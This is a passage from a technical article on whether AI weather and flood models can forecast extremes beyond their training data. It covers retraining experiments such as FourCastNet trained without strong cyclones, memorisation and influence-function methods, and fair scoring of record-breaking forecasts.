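In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the Full and Rand forecasts predicted that Lee's central pressure would fall below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every noTC forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, and none had its pressure fall below 980 hPa within five days.

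The other storms followed the same pattern. Full and Rand forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The noTC forecasts that began before a storm reached 988 hPa had some skill for a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near that limit, and the pressure barely went below 980 hPa. The noTC forecasts that began after a storm had passed the limit predicted that it would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

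Since Rand did about as well as Full, the smaller training set cannot explain the failure. The noTC networks also matched the Full networks on average global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A test that scored only the tracks would therefore have missed the failure. A cyclone's track depends largely on winds over a wide area, and those winds are not rare.

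### What transfer between oceans shows

The noTC result shows that FourCastNet could not learn from weak storms how Category 5 storms develop. The Full networks may forecast Category 5 storms by interpolating between the strong cyclones in their training data, or they may have learned from those cyclones how an intense storm grows. Deleting the strong cyclones would remove either ability, so the noTC result does not distinguish between them.

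Some networks were trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean, either the Western Pacific (noWP) or the North Atlantic (noNA). The noWP networks forecast strengthening for all the Western Pacific test storms, and the noNA networks did so for all the North Atlantic ones. Many of these forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. They were less accurate overall than the Full networks' forecasts, but noWP did about as well as Full for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms.

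This is good evidence against purely local recall. In an article for SIAM News, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that FourCastNet learned structures that different regions share, even though its inputs implicitly reveal location. The transfer does not show that the model can extrapolate to storms stronger than those it trained on, because the training data still included cyclones in other oceans as strong as the test storms. The Atlantic test was also the easier one, since Atlantic storms account for only about 9% of the weather states removed from noTC's training data.

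It is unclear why accuracy fell. Sun and colleagues suggest that it may be because the one-ocean networks had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, but differences between the Atlantic and Pacific may also have contributed. Comparison with Rand cannot separate these explanations because Rand keeps every strong cyclone. A better control would delete the same number of strong cyclones, spread across all oceans.

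The researchers also checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, a physical relation between pressure and wind in a cyclone:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here *g* is gravitational acceleration, *V* is the wind speed around the storm, *r* is the distance from its centre, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For a 50 m/s wind 50 km from the centre, with *f* at 0.00005 per second, a surface of constant pressure must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. ERA5 cyclones satisfy the relation. Forecasts from both Full and noTC violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the Full forecasts were no more consistent with it than the noTC ones.

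The Full networks had therefore learned to forecast a storm's central pressure without reproducing the balance between its pressure and wind. The noTC networks did not reproduce the balance either, but that cannot be the main reason they failed, because the Full networks still forecast the storms without it.

### Whether the result extends to later models

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and because it costs much less to train than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. They expect newer models to fail to extrapolate too, since those models also learn from data how one weather state leads to the next. They also cite a comparison in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models. That makes it less likely that they picked a weak model, but models that score similarly on familiar storms may still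 behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

Evidence from other models is mixed and comes from different kinds of test. *Beyond the record* reaches a more favourable conclusion about AI, but this does not contradict the noTC result. Its records are local, so a model may have trained on equally extreme weather elsewhere, as the noWP and noNA networks did.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* tests a rainfall model, StormGen, on 96 withheld storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen generated 32 possible continuations of each storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

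That looks more like extrapolation than anything noTC produced, but StormGen had an easier task. Its developers set it to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to forecast from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. StormGen's storms also tend to be too long and too wet. For Harvey, its median 24-hour rainfall over two Houston watersheds was 268 mm, against 168 mm in the reference data. A model with that bias will produce some storms beyond the training limit even if it has not learned what makes storms strong. The 34.4% is also hard to interpret without the same figure from a model trained on those storms.

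The cyclone result is therefore strong evidence about FourCastNet and a good reason to doubt untested claims about similar models, but it leaves open whether other neural networks can extrapolate to stronger storms.

### River models without large floods

In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on 498 US river basins together. The network processes a sequence one day at a time and carries an internal memory forward. The training data included only years in which the river peaked at or below its five-year flood, the flow it has a 20% chance of exceeding in any given year. They then tested the network on years between 1996 and 2014 with larger floods.

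They compared it with three other models. The first was an LSTM that has to account for all the water entering and leaving a basin. The second was the Sacramento model, a simpler hydrological model, which they recalibrated without the large floods. The third was the US National Water Model, which represents the physical processes in more detail. They could not recalibrate this one without the large floods, which gave it an advantage. The table gives median results for the years with large floods.

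| Model | Large floods removed from its data | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | Bias in the highest 2% of flows | Error in peak timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes | 0.81 | −17% | 0.36 days |
| Water-conserving LSTM | Yes | 0.77 | −24% | 0.42 days |
| Sacramento | Yes | 0.66 | −31% | 0.72 days |
| National Water Model | No | 0.67 | −20% | 0.62 days |

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency compares a model's squared errors with the natural variation in the flow:

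efficiency = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the observed flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The LSTM did best on all three measures. It also had the lowest average error in predicting the size of the annual peak at most levels of rarity, although the National Water Model did slightly better for floods between the 25-year and 100-year levels. Forcing the LSTM to conserve water made it worse, so adding this physical constraint did not by itself improve extrapolation.

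The LSTM's efficiency of 0.81 is higher than the 0.71 it scored in an ordinary test period, but that doesn't mean it predicted large floods better than ordinary flows. Efficiency also rises when flow varies more, as it does in flood years. For example, if the mean squared error stays at 1 while the variance of the flow rises from 4 to 10, the efficiency rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the test with slightly different rules and added a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model called HBV. Over the whole test period, the median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. The LSTM's advantage disappeared for floods rarer than the 25-year level, where its ranking against the hybrid changed with the random seed and the two models differed less from each other than the seeds did.

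All the models did badly on the rarest floods, with errors close to 60% of the observed peak. The LSTM's design capped its output, and the data for some floods may have been wrong. In two Oregon basins, the recorded rainfall during a major flood was less than the water that flowed out. Unless melting snow supplied the difference, no model that conserves water could have matched the flood from those inputs. A failure on a held-out extreme can therefore result from bad measurements as well as from a poorly learned response.

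### Why the floods and cyclones gave different results

The hydrologists set a separate threshold for each river, while the noTC rule applied one pressure limit to the whole tropics. A flow that is extreme in a dry basin may be routine in a wet one. The LSTM trained on hundreds of basins at once, so its data probably still contained flows as large, relative to basin area, as many of the test floods. In this respect the river experiments resemble noWP and noNA more than noTC. Frame and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LSTMs transfer information between basins. To match noTC, hydrologists would have to delete every flow above a single limit in millimetres per day from all the basins.

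The river models also received the rain that caused the flood as an input, so they only had to convert rain into flow. FourCastNet had to forecast the storm's growth itself, and a five-day forecast takes 20 steps, each starting from the output of the last. If it strengthens the storm too little in one step, the next step starts from a storm that is too weak.

The two tests also differed in how far they went beyond the training data. In the river test, 1,260 of Frame and colleagues' 1,620 test years were just beyond the training limit, between the 5-year and 25-year flood levels. The cyclone test left out everything between 988 and 970 hPa.

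Finally, the groups used different standards of success. The hydrologists mainly tested whether the LSTM beat other models that were also trained without the large floods, and it usually did. Sun and colleagues compared a network trained without the extremes with a matched network trained with them. Frame and colleagues also trained an LSTM on consecutive years that included large floods, but this training period differed in length and dates, so the LSTM is not a matched control. The river studies therefore show that LSTMs predict unfamiliar floods about as well as conventional models or better, but they do not measure how much accuracy the LSTMs lost when large floods were removed from training.

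### A memorisation score for one event

Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score compares a network's accuracy on a case with and without that case in the training data. They calculate that estimating it to within 0.1 for each of 50,000 images by deleting one image at a time would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. About 1,400 of the networks had trained on any given image and about 600 had not, so they could estimate every image's score from the same 2,000 networks.

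Extremes such as crop losses have a size rather than a correct label, so the score has to use error instead of accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes a similar change. It trained 100 networks on random 80% subsets and measured how much including a rare image reduced the network's loss on it, where loss is the quantity that training minimises. For one extreme event, the score becomes

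event score = average error without the event − average error with the event

Both averages are over several seeds, and the networks trained with the event lose an equal amount of other data.

Suppose five yield networks trained with the 2012 harvests miss the 2012 yield by 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 bushels per acre, an average of 5. Five trained without those harvests miss by 9, 14, 11, 12 and 9, an average of 11. The event score is the difference between the averages, 6 bushels, with a standard error of about 1.2. If predicting an ordinary year would miss by 25 bushels, the first group improves on that by 20 bushels and the second by 14. Leaving the 2012 harvests out of training therefore removes about 30% of the skill.

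The evaluator has to delete the 2012 harvests of all counties together, because the model could otherwise learn about the drought from neighbouring counties, which would bring the score close to zero. The score is also close to zero if another year is nearly identical to the deleted one. The evaluator should compare a score well above zero with the score of an ordinary year, because training on any year usually reduces the error for that year.

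A version of Feldman and Zhang's method can provide all these figures for a small model. With 40 years of harvests, the evaluator could train 100 networks, each on 28 randomly chosen years. Each year would be missing from about 30 networks, so every year could be scored using networks trained without it. About eight networks would lack both 1988 and 2012. If those eight do much worse on 2012 than the networks that lack 2012 but include 1988, the forecast depended on the earlier drought as an analogue. With so few networks, only a large difference would be convincing.

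### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training case without retraining. If *N* is the number of training cases, the estimate is

change in error on the event ≈ (1/N) × g_event · H⁻¹ · g_case

*g_case* measures how the error on the training case changes as the model's weights change, and *g_event* measures the same for the event under test. *H* is the curvature of the average error over all *N* training cases, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product H⁻¹ · g_case gives the direction in which the weights would move if the model were retrained without the case, and *g_event* converts that movement into a change in error on the event.

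For example, suppose a model with one weight always predicts the average of ten past yields, nine of 150 bushels and one of 100, so its forecast is 145. If the loss is half the squared error, *H* is 1 and *g_case* for the bad year is 145 − 100 = 45. The formula then gives an estimated increase of 45/10 = 4.5 bushels in the forecast when the bad year is deleted. The true increase is 5 bushels, from 145 to 150.

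The approximation gets worse as more data are removed. If five of the ten yields are 150 bushels and five are 100, the model predicts 125. Deleting the five bad years raises the forecast by 25 bushels, but the five influence estimates add up to only 12.5. Influence functions are therefore poorly suited to an experiment like noTC, which removes a quarter of the data, even without the complications of neural networks.

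*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought influence functions into machine learning, derives the formula for a model at the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped error surface. A neural network's error surface has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The formula's estimates still agreed well with retraining on handwritten digits. However, the neural network's retraining started from its existing weights, which could retain traces of the deleted case.

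Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining from scratch. The two agreed well for a simple linear classifier and poorly for neural networks. Most of the disagreement arose because the estimates approximate how a trained network would adjust to the removal of one case while keeping its other predictions nearly unchanged. Retraining shows what the network would have predicted if it had never trained on that case, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites more recent studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

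A newer method called MAGIC avoids much of this problem by tracing the effect of each training case back through the entire training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it predicts the effects of changing the training data almost perfectly, but needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for every prediction. That is a lot of computation for thousands of predictions, but it may be acceptable for a single heatwave if the evaluator can rerun the original training.

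Influence estimates are most useful for choosing which training cases to delete. If they rank the 1988 drought as the case that most affects the 2012 forecast, the evaluator can retrain without 1988 and measure the effect directly.

### When retraining costs too much

Each FourCastNet network took about seven days to train on four high-end processors, so the 25 networks used about 700 processor-days. Larger models take far more computing time. An evaluator with limited computing time can remove one class of events instead of several, but should keep the matched control and at least a few seeds, because the result is hard to interpret without them.

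Another option is to retrain a smaller version of the model. This can show whether the training data and general design allow extrapolation, although the full-sized model may behave differently. Retraining only the last layer is quicker but can miss memorisation. When Feldman and Zhang tried it, it failed completely to detect memorised images, because most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers.

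Fine-tuning on altered data is a better compromise. In their study of the Dubai storm, Sun and colleagues judged that retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch would take too much compute, so they fine-tuned GraphCast on data with weakened storms. A fine-tuned model starts from weights that already reflect the original extremes, so good forecasts may rely on what the model retains from them. Bad forecasts may mean that the model has learned the alteration itself. Fine-tuning a second model for just as long on data with unrelated storms weakened would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

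The same study examined which parts of the world influence a six-hour forecast of Dubai's rain. For GraphCast and AIFS, these included places far from Dubai. This check needs no retraining, but Sun and colleagues note that a model can use data from distant places without having learned from storms there.

If the evaluator cannot change the model, the best substitute is to test it on extremes that happened after its training ended. Some developers also release versions of a model with different training cut-offs. If one version's training data include a heatwave and another's do not, comparing their forecasts of it gives a rough event score with little extra work. The later version has also trained on other recent weather, so the evaluator should check how much better it is on ordinary days before attributing the difference to the heatwave.

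## Scoring predictions of extremes fairly

An evaluator who cannot retrain a model can still score its forecasts of extremes that occurred after its training period, but the result may depend as much on the scoring method as on the model. In 2026, three groups compared AI and physical forecasts of record-breaking weather. One found that a physical model did better and that the AI models had trouble extrapolating. The other two found that AI models did better, at least for heat. Much of the disagreement comes from how the groups selected cases and which dataset they treated as true.

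### A ranking that reverses on records

In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. They found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any 2020 value beyond those limits as a record, which gave 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind.

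Over all 2020 weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, the time between the start of a forecast and the weather it predicts. The gap was widest at short lead times. The ranking also reversed in 2018, and when the researchers kept only the largest record per month in each grid cell so that a long heatwave did not count many times.

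The AI models' errors on records grew almost linearly with the margin by which the event beat the old record. Most of this growth was bias, because the models underestimated the heat, cold or wind by more as the margin increased. HRES had much less of this bias. The AI models also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. They attribute the difference to HRES solving physical equations, which still hold beyond the record, whereas the AI models learn only from past weather. They expected AI models that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, since those train on the same data.

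Selecting cases by what happened favours models that forecast extremes too often, so they also made a second selection based on the forecasts, using cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, even though the operational GraphCast had an unfair advantage because its fine-tuning data, from 2016 to 2021, included the test year.

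Selecting cases by forecast removes the bias towards exaggeration, but it cannot reveal a cap on a model's forecasts, because a model that never forecasts beyond the old record would contribute no cases to the selection.

### Why a perfect forecast falls short on extremes

Even a perfect forecast underestimates extremes when the evaluator selects them by outcome. Suppose the outcome, in standard deviations from normal, has two independent parts:

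Y = m + e

The forecaster knows *m* in advance, but nobody can predict *e*. Both are normally distributed around zero, *m* with a variance of 0.8 and *e* with a variance of 0.2. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the inputs. Here the conditional mean is *m*, and this prediction has no bias over all cases.

Now take only the cases in which the outcome was 2. Some of them had *m* = 2 and *e* = 0, but the combination *m* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.5 is about 1.6 times as common, because large values of *m* are rare. Extreme outcomes therefore tend to include some bad luck that no forecast could contain. For normal distributions, the average forecast among cases with outcome *y* is

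E[m | Y = y] = y × Var(m) / [Var(m) + Var(e)] = 0.8y

The perfect forecast averages 1.6 when the outcome is 2, and 3.2 when the outcome is 4. The shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 0.4 to 0.8, although nothing caps the forecast. The forecast also predicts too few extremes, exceeding 2 in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% for outcomes.

*Beyond the record* shows that the shortfall does not depend on the normal distribution. For a given forecast situation, raising the threshold discards the mildest of the selected outcomes, so the average of the rest rises or stays the same, while the forecast does not change.

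If the evaluator selects cases by forecast instead, the problem disappears. Among all cases in which the perfect forecast was 2, the outcomes average exactly 2.

### Telling a cap from the effect of selection

The almost linear growth in error is therefore weak evidence of a cap, but how fast the error grows can be informative. Suppose a second model has equally good information about *m* but never forecasts more than 2.

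| Outcome | Average shortfall, perfect forecast | Average shortfall, forecast capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Well beyond the cap, the capped model's shortfall grows by about one unit for each extra unit of outcome, while the perfect forecast's grows by only 0.2, the unpredictable share of the variance. An evaluator can estimate that share from ordinary cases. If two-day forecasts are typically off by 1 °C in a place where July temperatures have a standard deviation of 4 °C, the share is about 1/16. Selection should then add only about 0.06 °C of shortfall per extra degree, so a much steeper slope would need another explanation. The comparison is rough when it pools places with different climates, because the mix of places changes as the margin grows.

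Grouping outcomes by forecast gives a second check. When the capped model forecasts 2, the outcome averages about 2.3, because the model also forecasts 2 whenever it should have forecast a higher value.

Selection does not explain why HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on the same records. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison is unfair because the AI models estimate a conditional mean, which smooths out extremes, whereas HRES is one simulation of how the weather might unfold.

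This difference can explain why HRES forecast a more realistic number of records, but not why its errors on them were smaller. In the example above, one perfect simulation would be *m* plus a new random value with the same variance as *e*. When the outcome is 2, that simulation also averages 1.6, but the added randomness raises its root-mean-square error from 0.57 to 0.72. So a forecast isn't more accurate on records just because it is unsmoothed. HRES must have contained more information about the records, leaned towards extremes in general, or benefited from the data used to measure the errors.

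Wessel and colleagues compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of simulations that together represent the range of possible weather. HRES predicted temperatures above that average in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member of a perfect ensemble would do so only about half the time.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only after extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated outcomes of which one third of the variance was predictable. They compared the perfect forecast with an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the extremist forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large, 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, its error was smaller, 1.61 against 2.12.

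A forecaster who expects scrutiny only after disasters therefore does well by always predicting one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that checks its sales forecast only when it sells out of strawberries by midday. On those days, even a forecast with the right probabilities will look too low.

Averaging squared errors over all cases is also biased. A forecast that shows a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm occurred. Messori and colleagues point out that this double penalty favors the smooth forecasts typical of deterministic AI models, which issue a single value. The same smoothing lowers the models' scores on record-breaking events, so part of the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found could come from the scoring method.

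### Scores that count false alarms

A single value cannot express a 10% chance of a record, so a fairer test compares probabilities. It should use a proper score, one that is best on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For whether a record occurs, the usual choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of a record, and *o* is 1 if the record happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

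The Brier score ignores how far the event exceeds the record. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers size as well by adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The threshold-weighted version, twCRPS, adds up only those above a chosen value *t*, such as the old record:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [P(z) − o(z)]² dz

*P(z)* is the forecast probability that the outcome exceeds *z*, and *o(z)* is 1 if it does and 0 if not.

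Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the temperature is equally likely to be 38, 39, 41 or 43 °C. An honest ensemble has one member at each of these values. An exaggerated ensemble adds 2 °C to every member. If the outcome is 41 °C, the honest ensemble scores 0.5² = 0.25 for the degree between 40 and 41, because it gave each temperature in that range a 50% chance of being exceeded. It scores 0.25² × 2 = 0.125 for the two degrees between 41 and 43, for a total of 0.375.

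| Outcome | twCRPS, honest forecast | twCRPS, exaggerated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 0.375 | 1.188 |
| 39 °C | 0.375 | 1.188 |
| 41 °C | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| 43 °C | 1.375 | 0.688 |
| Average over the two records | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Average over all four outcomes | 0.625 | 0.938 |

The exaggerated forecast scores better on the two record days but worse overall, because it loses more from false alarms on the other two days than it gains on the record days. The honest forecast also has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.31. To avoid rewarding exaggeration, the evaluator has to set the threshold from historical data before looking at the outcomes, and average the scores over every case.

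Researchers usually report the result as skill, the percentage by which a model's average score improves on that of a reference forecast. A skill of 20% means the model's average score is one fifth lower than the reference's.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied these scores to single-valued forecasts by converting each model's values into probabilities with the same statistical procedure. The procedure assumes only that a higher forecast should mean a higher outcome. They used the twCRPS to compare GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES for 2020. GraphCast and FuXi scored best in most settings, and raising the threshold to record level left the ranking largely unchanged.

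This is good evidence that the AI forecasts contained useful information about records, but little evidence that they predicted the size of those records correctly. The conversion depends only on the order of a model's forecasts. A model that placed every record within half a degree below the old one would score just as well, provided that it still ranked the cases correctly. The procedure also fits the probabilities to the test data, so the scores show the best that a correction could achieve.

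### Probabilistic models at the record

Wessel and colleagues tested AI models that produce their own ensembles. They scored temperature forecasts over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They used ECMWF's physical ensemble as the reference and took the thresholds from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017.

For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 24%, WeatherGen had 21%, and the physical ensemble with a standard statistical correction had 14%. The two AI models' probabilities were also about right on average, with 0.94 to 0.97 observed records for each one they forecast. The uncorrected physical ensemble gave records too little probability, with 1.48 observed for each one forecast.

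Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physical member even in the forecast issued 12 hours before, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed.

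The share of missed records is easy to understand, but it is not a proper score. The statistically corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16% of records, about as few as the AI models, partly because it predicted too many. Only 0.72 records occurred for each one it predicted. The Brier score penalizes those false alarms, and the corrected ensemble scored clearly worse on it than both AI models.

### Beyond the record, and where the gains come from

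*Beyond the record* also covers 2022 but adds cold and wind. It raises the threshold in steps of record depth, which is the margin beyond the record in units of local year-to-year variability. It compares the AI models WeatherNext 2, U-Cast, GenCast-mini and ArchesWeatherGen with ECMWF's physical ensemble. The table gives their twCRPS skill for forecasts two days ahead, measured against ERA5.

| Extreme | Skill at the old record | Skill at depth 2 | Observed cases at depth 2 |
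|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four models | 18 to 34% | 55 to 62% | 28 |
| Cold, all four models | 34 to 41% | 20 to 42% | 203 |
| Wind, three models | 16 to 19% | Positive | 200 |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | −37% | 200 |

The advantages shrink with lead time. Ten days ahead, skill for heat at the old record is only 2 to 10%, and WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast are about 5% worse than the physical ensemble for wind at depth 2.

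In the heat row, the AI models' lead grows as the heat becomes more extreme, but the study's breakdown of the scores suggests that much of this lead comes from cases in which the extreme heat did not occur. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain at the old record came from cases in which no record occurred. For the other three models, the share was 54 to 58%. At depth 2, three of the four AI models scored worse than the physical ensemble on the 28 cases in which such heat did occur, but better overall because they raised fewer false alarms. The physical ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times too often.

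A warning service needs a model that avoids false alarms, but this skill does not show that the model can predict the size of an event far beyond its training data. A forecaster who never predicted a depth-2 heatwave would score just as well on every day without one. The 28 cases are also too few to judge how well the models predict the events themselves.

The evidence for cold extremes is better. At depth 2, all four AI models improved on the cases that did occur. WeatherNext 2's average twCRPS on those cases was 0.38 °C, about half the physical ensemble's 0.74 °C. This is the most direct sign in either study that AI models can forecast events far beyond a local record, though the 203 cases may come from only a few cold spells.

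### The choice of reference data

No dataset records the true temperature everywhere, so evaluators measure errors against an estimate. Two common choices are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the state from which HRES starts its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed a common convention and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis, to avoid penalizing any model for differences between the datasets.

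*Beyond the record* repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and varied the reference. The table shows root-mean-square errors, in °C, for forecasts of record heat made two days ahead.

| Dataset that identifies the records | Dataset that measures the errors | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| ERA5 | Operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
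| Operational analysis | Operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |

With the same forecasts and records, HRES ranks worst when scored against ERA5 and best when scored against the operational analysis. The usual convention scores HRES against the operational analysis and the AI models against ERA5, so HRES's 0.87 looks clearly better than the AI models' 1.42 to 1.48. This gives HRES an easier target, because the records are moments when ERA5 was unusually hot, and Zhang and colleagues note that the operational analysis tends to be slightly milder then.

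The reversal also appears when cases are selected by forecast rather than by outcome. In the 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast record heat, GraphCast's error was smaller than HRES's when measured against ERA5 (1.07 °C versus 1.31 °C) but larger when measured against the operational analysis (1.09 °C versus 0.90 °C).

In one test, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, the operational analysis, and HRES again performed best. That reference also favours HRES in the table. The result is still some evidence for HRES, because fine-tuning on operational data should have removed much of GraphCast's disadvantage.

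The evidence for HRES's advantage is stronger for wind. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records regardless of which dataset was used to identify the records or to measure the errors. With ERA5 used for both, its error was 1.35 m/s, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 m/s for the AI models. Smoothing may explain the gap, since strong winds often occur in small areas that a conditional mean blurs. However, in cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, so the result still depends on how the evaluator selects cases.

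The choice of reference dataset also affects how probabilistic models score. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use the operational analysis. When scored against ERA5 instead, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage over the physical ensemble, which had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 did well against ERA5 and badly against the operational analysis. AI models seem to learn the peculiarities of whichever dataset they train on, such as how it represents temperatures in mountains.

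Weather stations are a more independent check, although both datasets use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier skill for record heat was 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen's was 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than the headline figures, but the AI models' advantage for heat is unlikely to come only from a favourable reference.

### Tropical cyclones

A model can score well and still make errors in the quantity that matters most. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. They scored each ensemble by how much probability it assigned to the storm's observed position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough data to score.

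FGN's peak winds were nevertheless too weak, and its ensemble had too little spread. GenCast had similar faults. A score averaged over the area around the storm did not reveal the weak winds, because it combined errors in position with errors in strength.

The researchers also tested whether the predicted storms combined wind and pressure realistically. They ranked the storms by wind and by central pressure, which removes any overall bias in strength, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN's training scores each variable at each location separately, so it does not directly reward the right combination of wind and pressure.

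This result suggests that FGN learned more than a set of separate averages. But comparing ranks is a loose test of physics, because it ignores how much the wind changes for a given change in pressure. The training data also contained many cyclones with the same relation between wind and pressure, and Chalumeau and colleagues say that reproducing it does not establish what mechanism the model learned. Their sample contained only storms that reached hurricane strength, so they could not measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

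### From skill to mechanism

The October studies show that some AI models can forecast beyond local records. For record heat, probabilistic AI models are at least competitive with ECMWF's physical ensemble and usually better. Physical models may still be better for the strongest winds. Messori and colleagues, who reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies in November 2026, still rank physical models ahead on records in general. However, only a handful of those studies address records, nearly all with deterministic models, and the review leaves out preprints, including the two October studies.

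We can't tell from either side's scores how the models make their forecasts. A good forecast of a local record may rely on analogues from other regions, as the Dubai forecasts probably did. Skill is also measured relative to a reference forecast, so a model's skill rises when the reference gets worse, as happened with the false alarms for deep heat records.

Underestimating records does not prove that a model interpolates. Even a model with a perfect structured response would underestimate them if part of the outcome were unpredictable and the evaluator selected cases by outcome. Zhang and colleagues' bias curves would be stronger evidence of interpolation if they were much steeper than selection alone would make them, and if the same pattern appeared when the evaluator grouped cases by forecast.

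Comparing two versions of one model avoids much of this difficulty. In the FourCastNet experiment, for example, selecting the test storms by outcome affected the networks trained with and without strong cyclones alike, so it cannot easily explain why only those trained without them failed.

### A scoring procedure

1. **Set the thresholds in advance.** Use the old local record and several depths beyond it, calculated from each model's own training years. For a ranking of several models, also use one common set of thresholds.
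2. **Compare forecasts of the same kind.** Match ensembles with ensembles, and start them from the same data if possible. Convert single-valued forecasts to probabilities in the same way for every model, and report the bias of the original values too.
3. **Score every case.** Report the Brier score for whether the threshold is crossed, the twCRPS for occurrence and size together, and the ordinary CRPS for the whole range of weather.
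4. **Separate events from non-events.** Show how much of any gain comes from each group, and compare the number of records forecast with the number observed.
5. **Plot the bias twice.** Group the cases by outcome and then by forecast. Compare the slope in the first plot with the unpredictable share of the variance. In the second, look for outcomes that systematically exceed the highest forecasts.
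6. **Change the reference.** Repeat the scoring with a second dataset and with station measurements. State which dataset defines the old record, which identifies the new ones and which measures the errors.
7. **Count weather events as well as grid cells.** To estimate uncertainty, resample blocks of consecutive days and keep all the grid cells for each day together. Wessel and colleagues used blocks of five days. If the deepest threshold leaves only one or two separate heatwaves, describe them individually and do not rank the models on them.

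## Comparing the model with tree ensembles and other simple models

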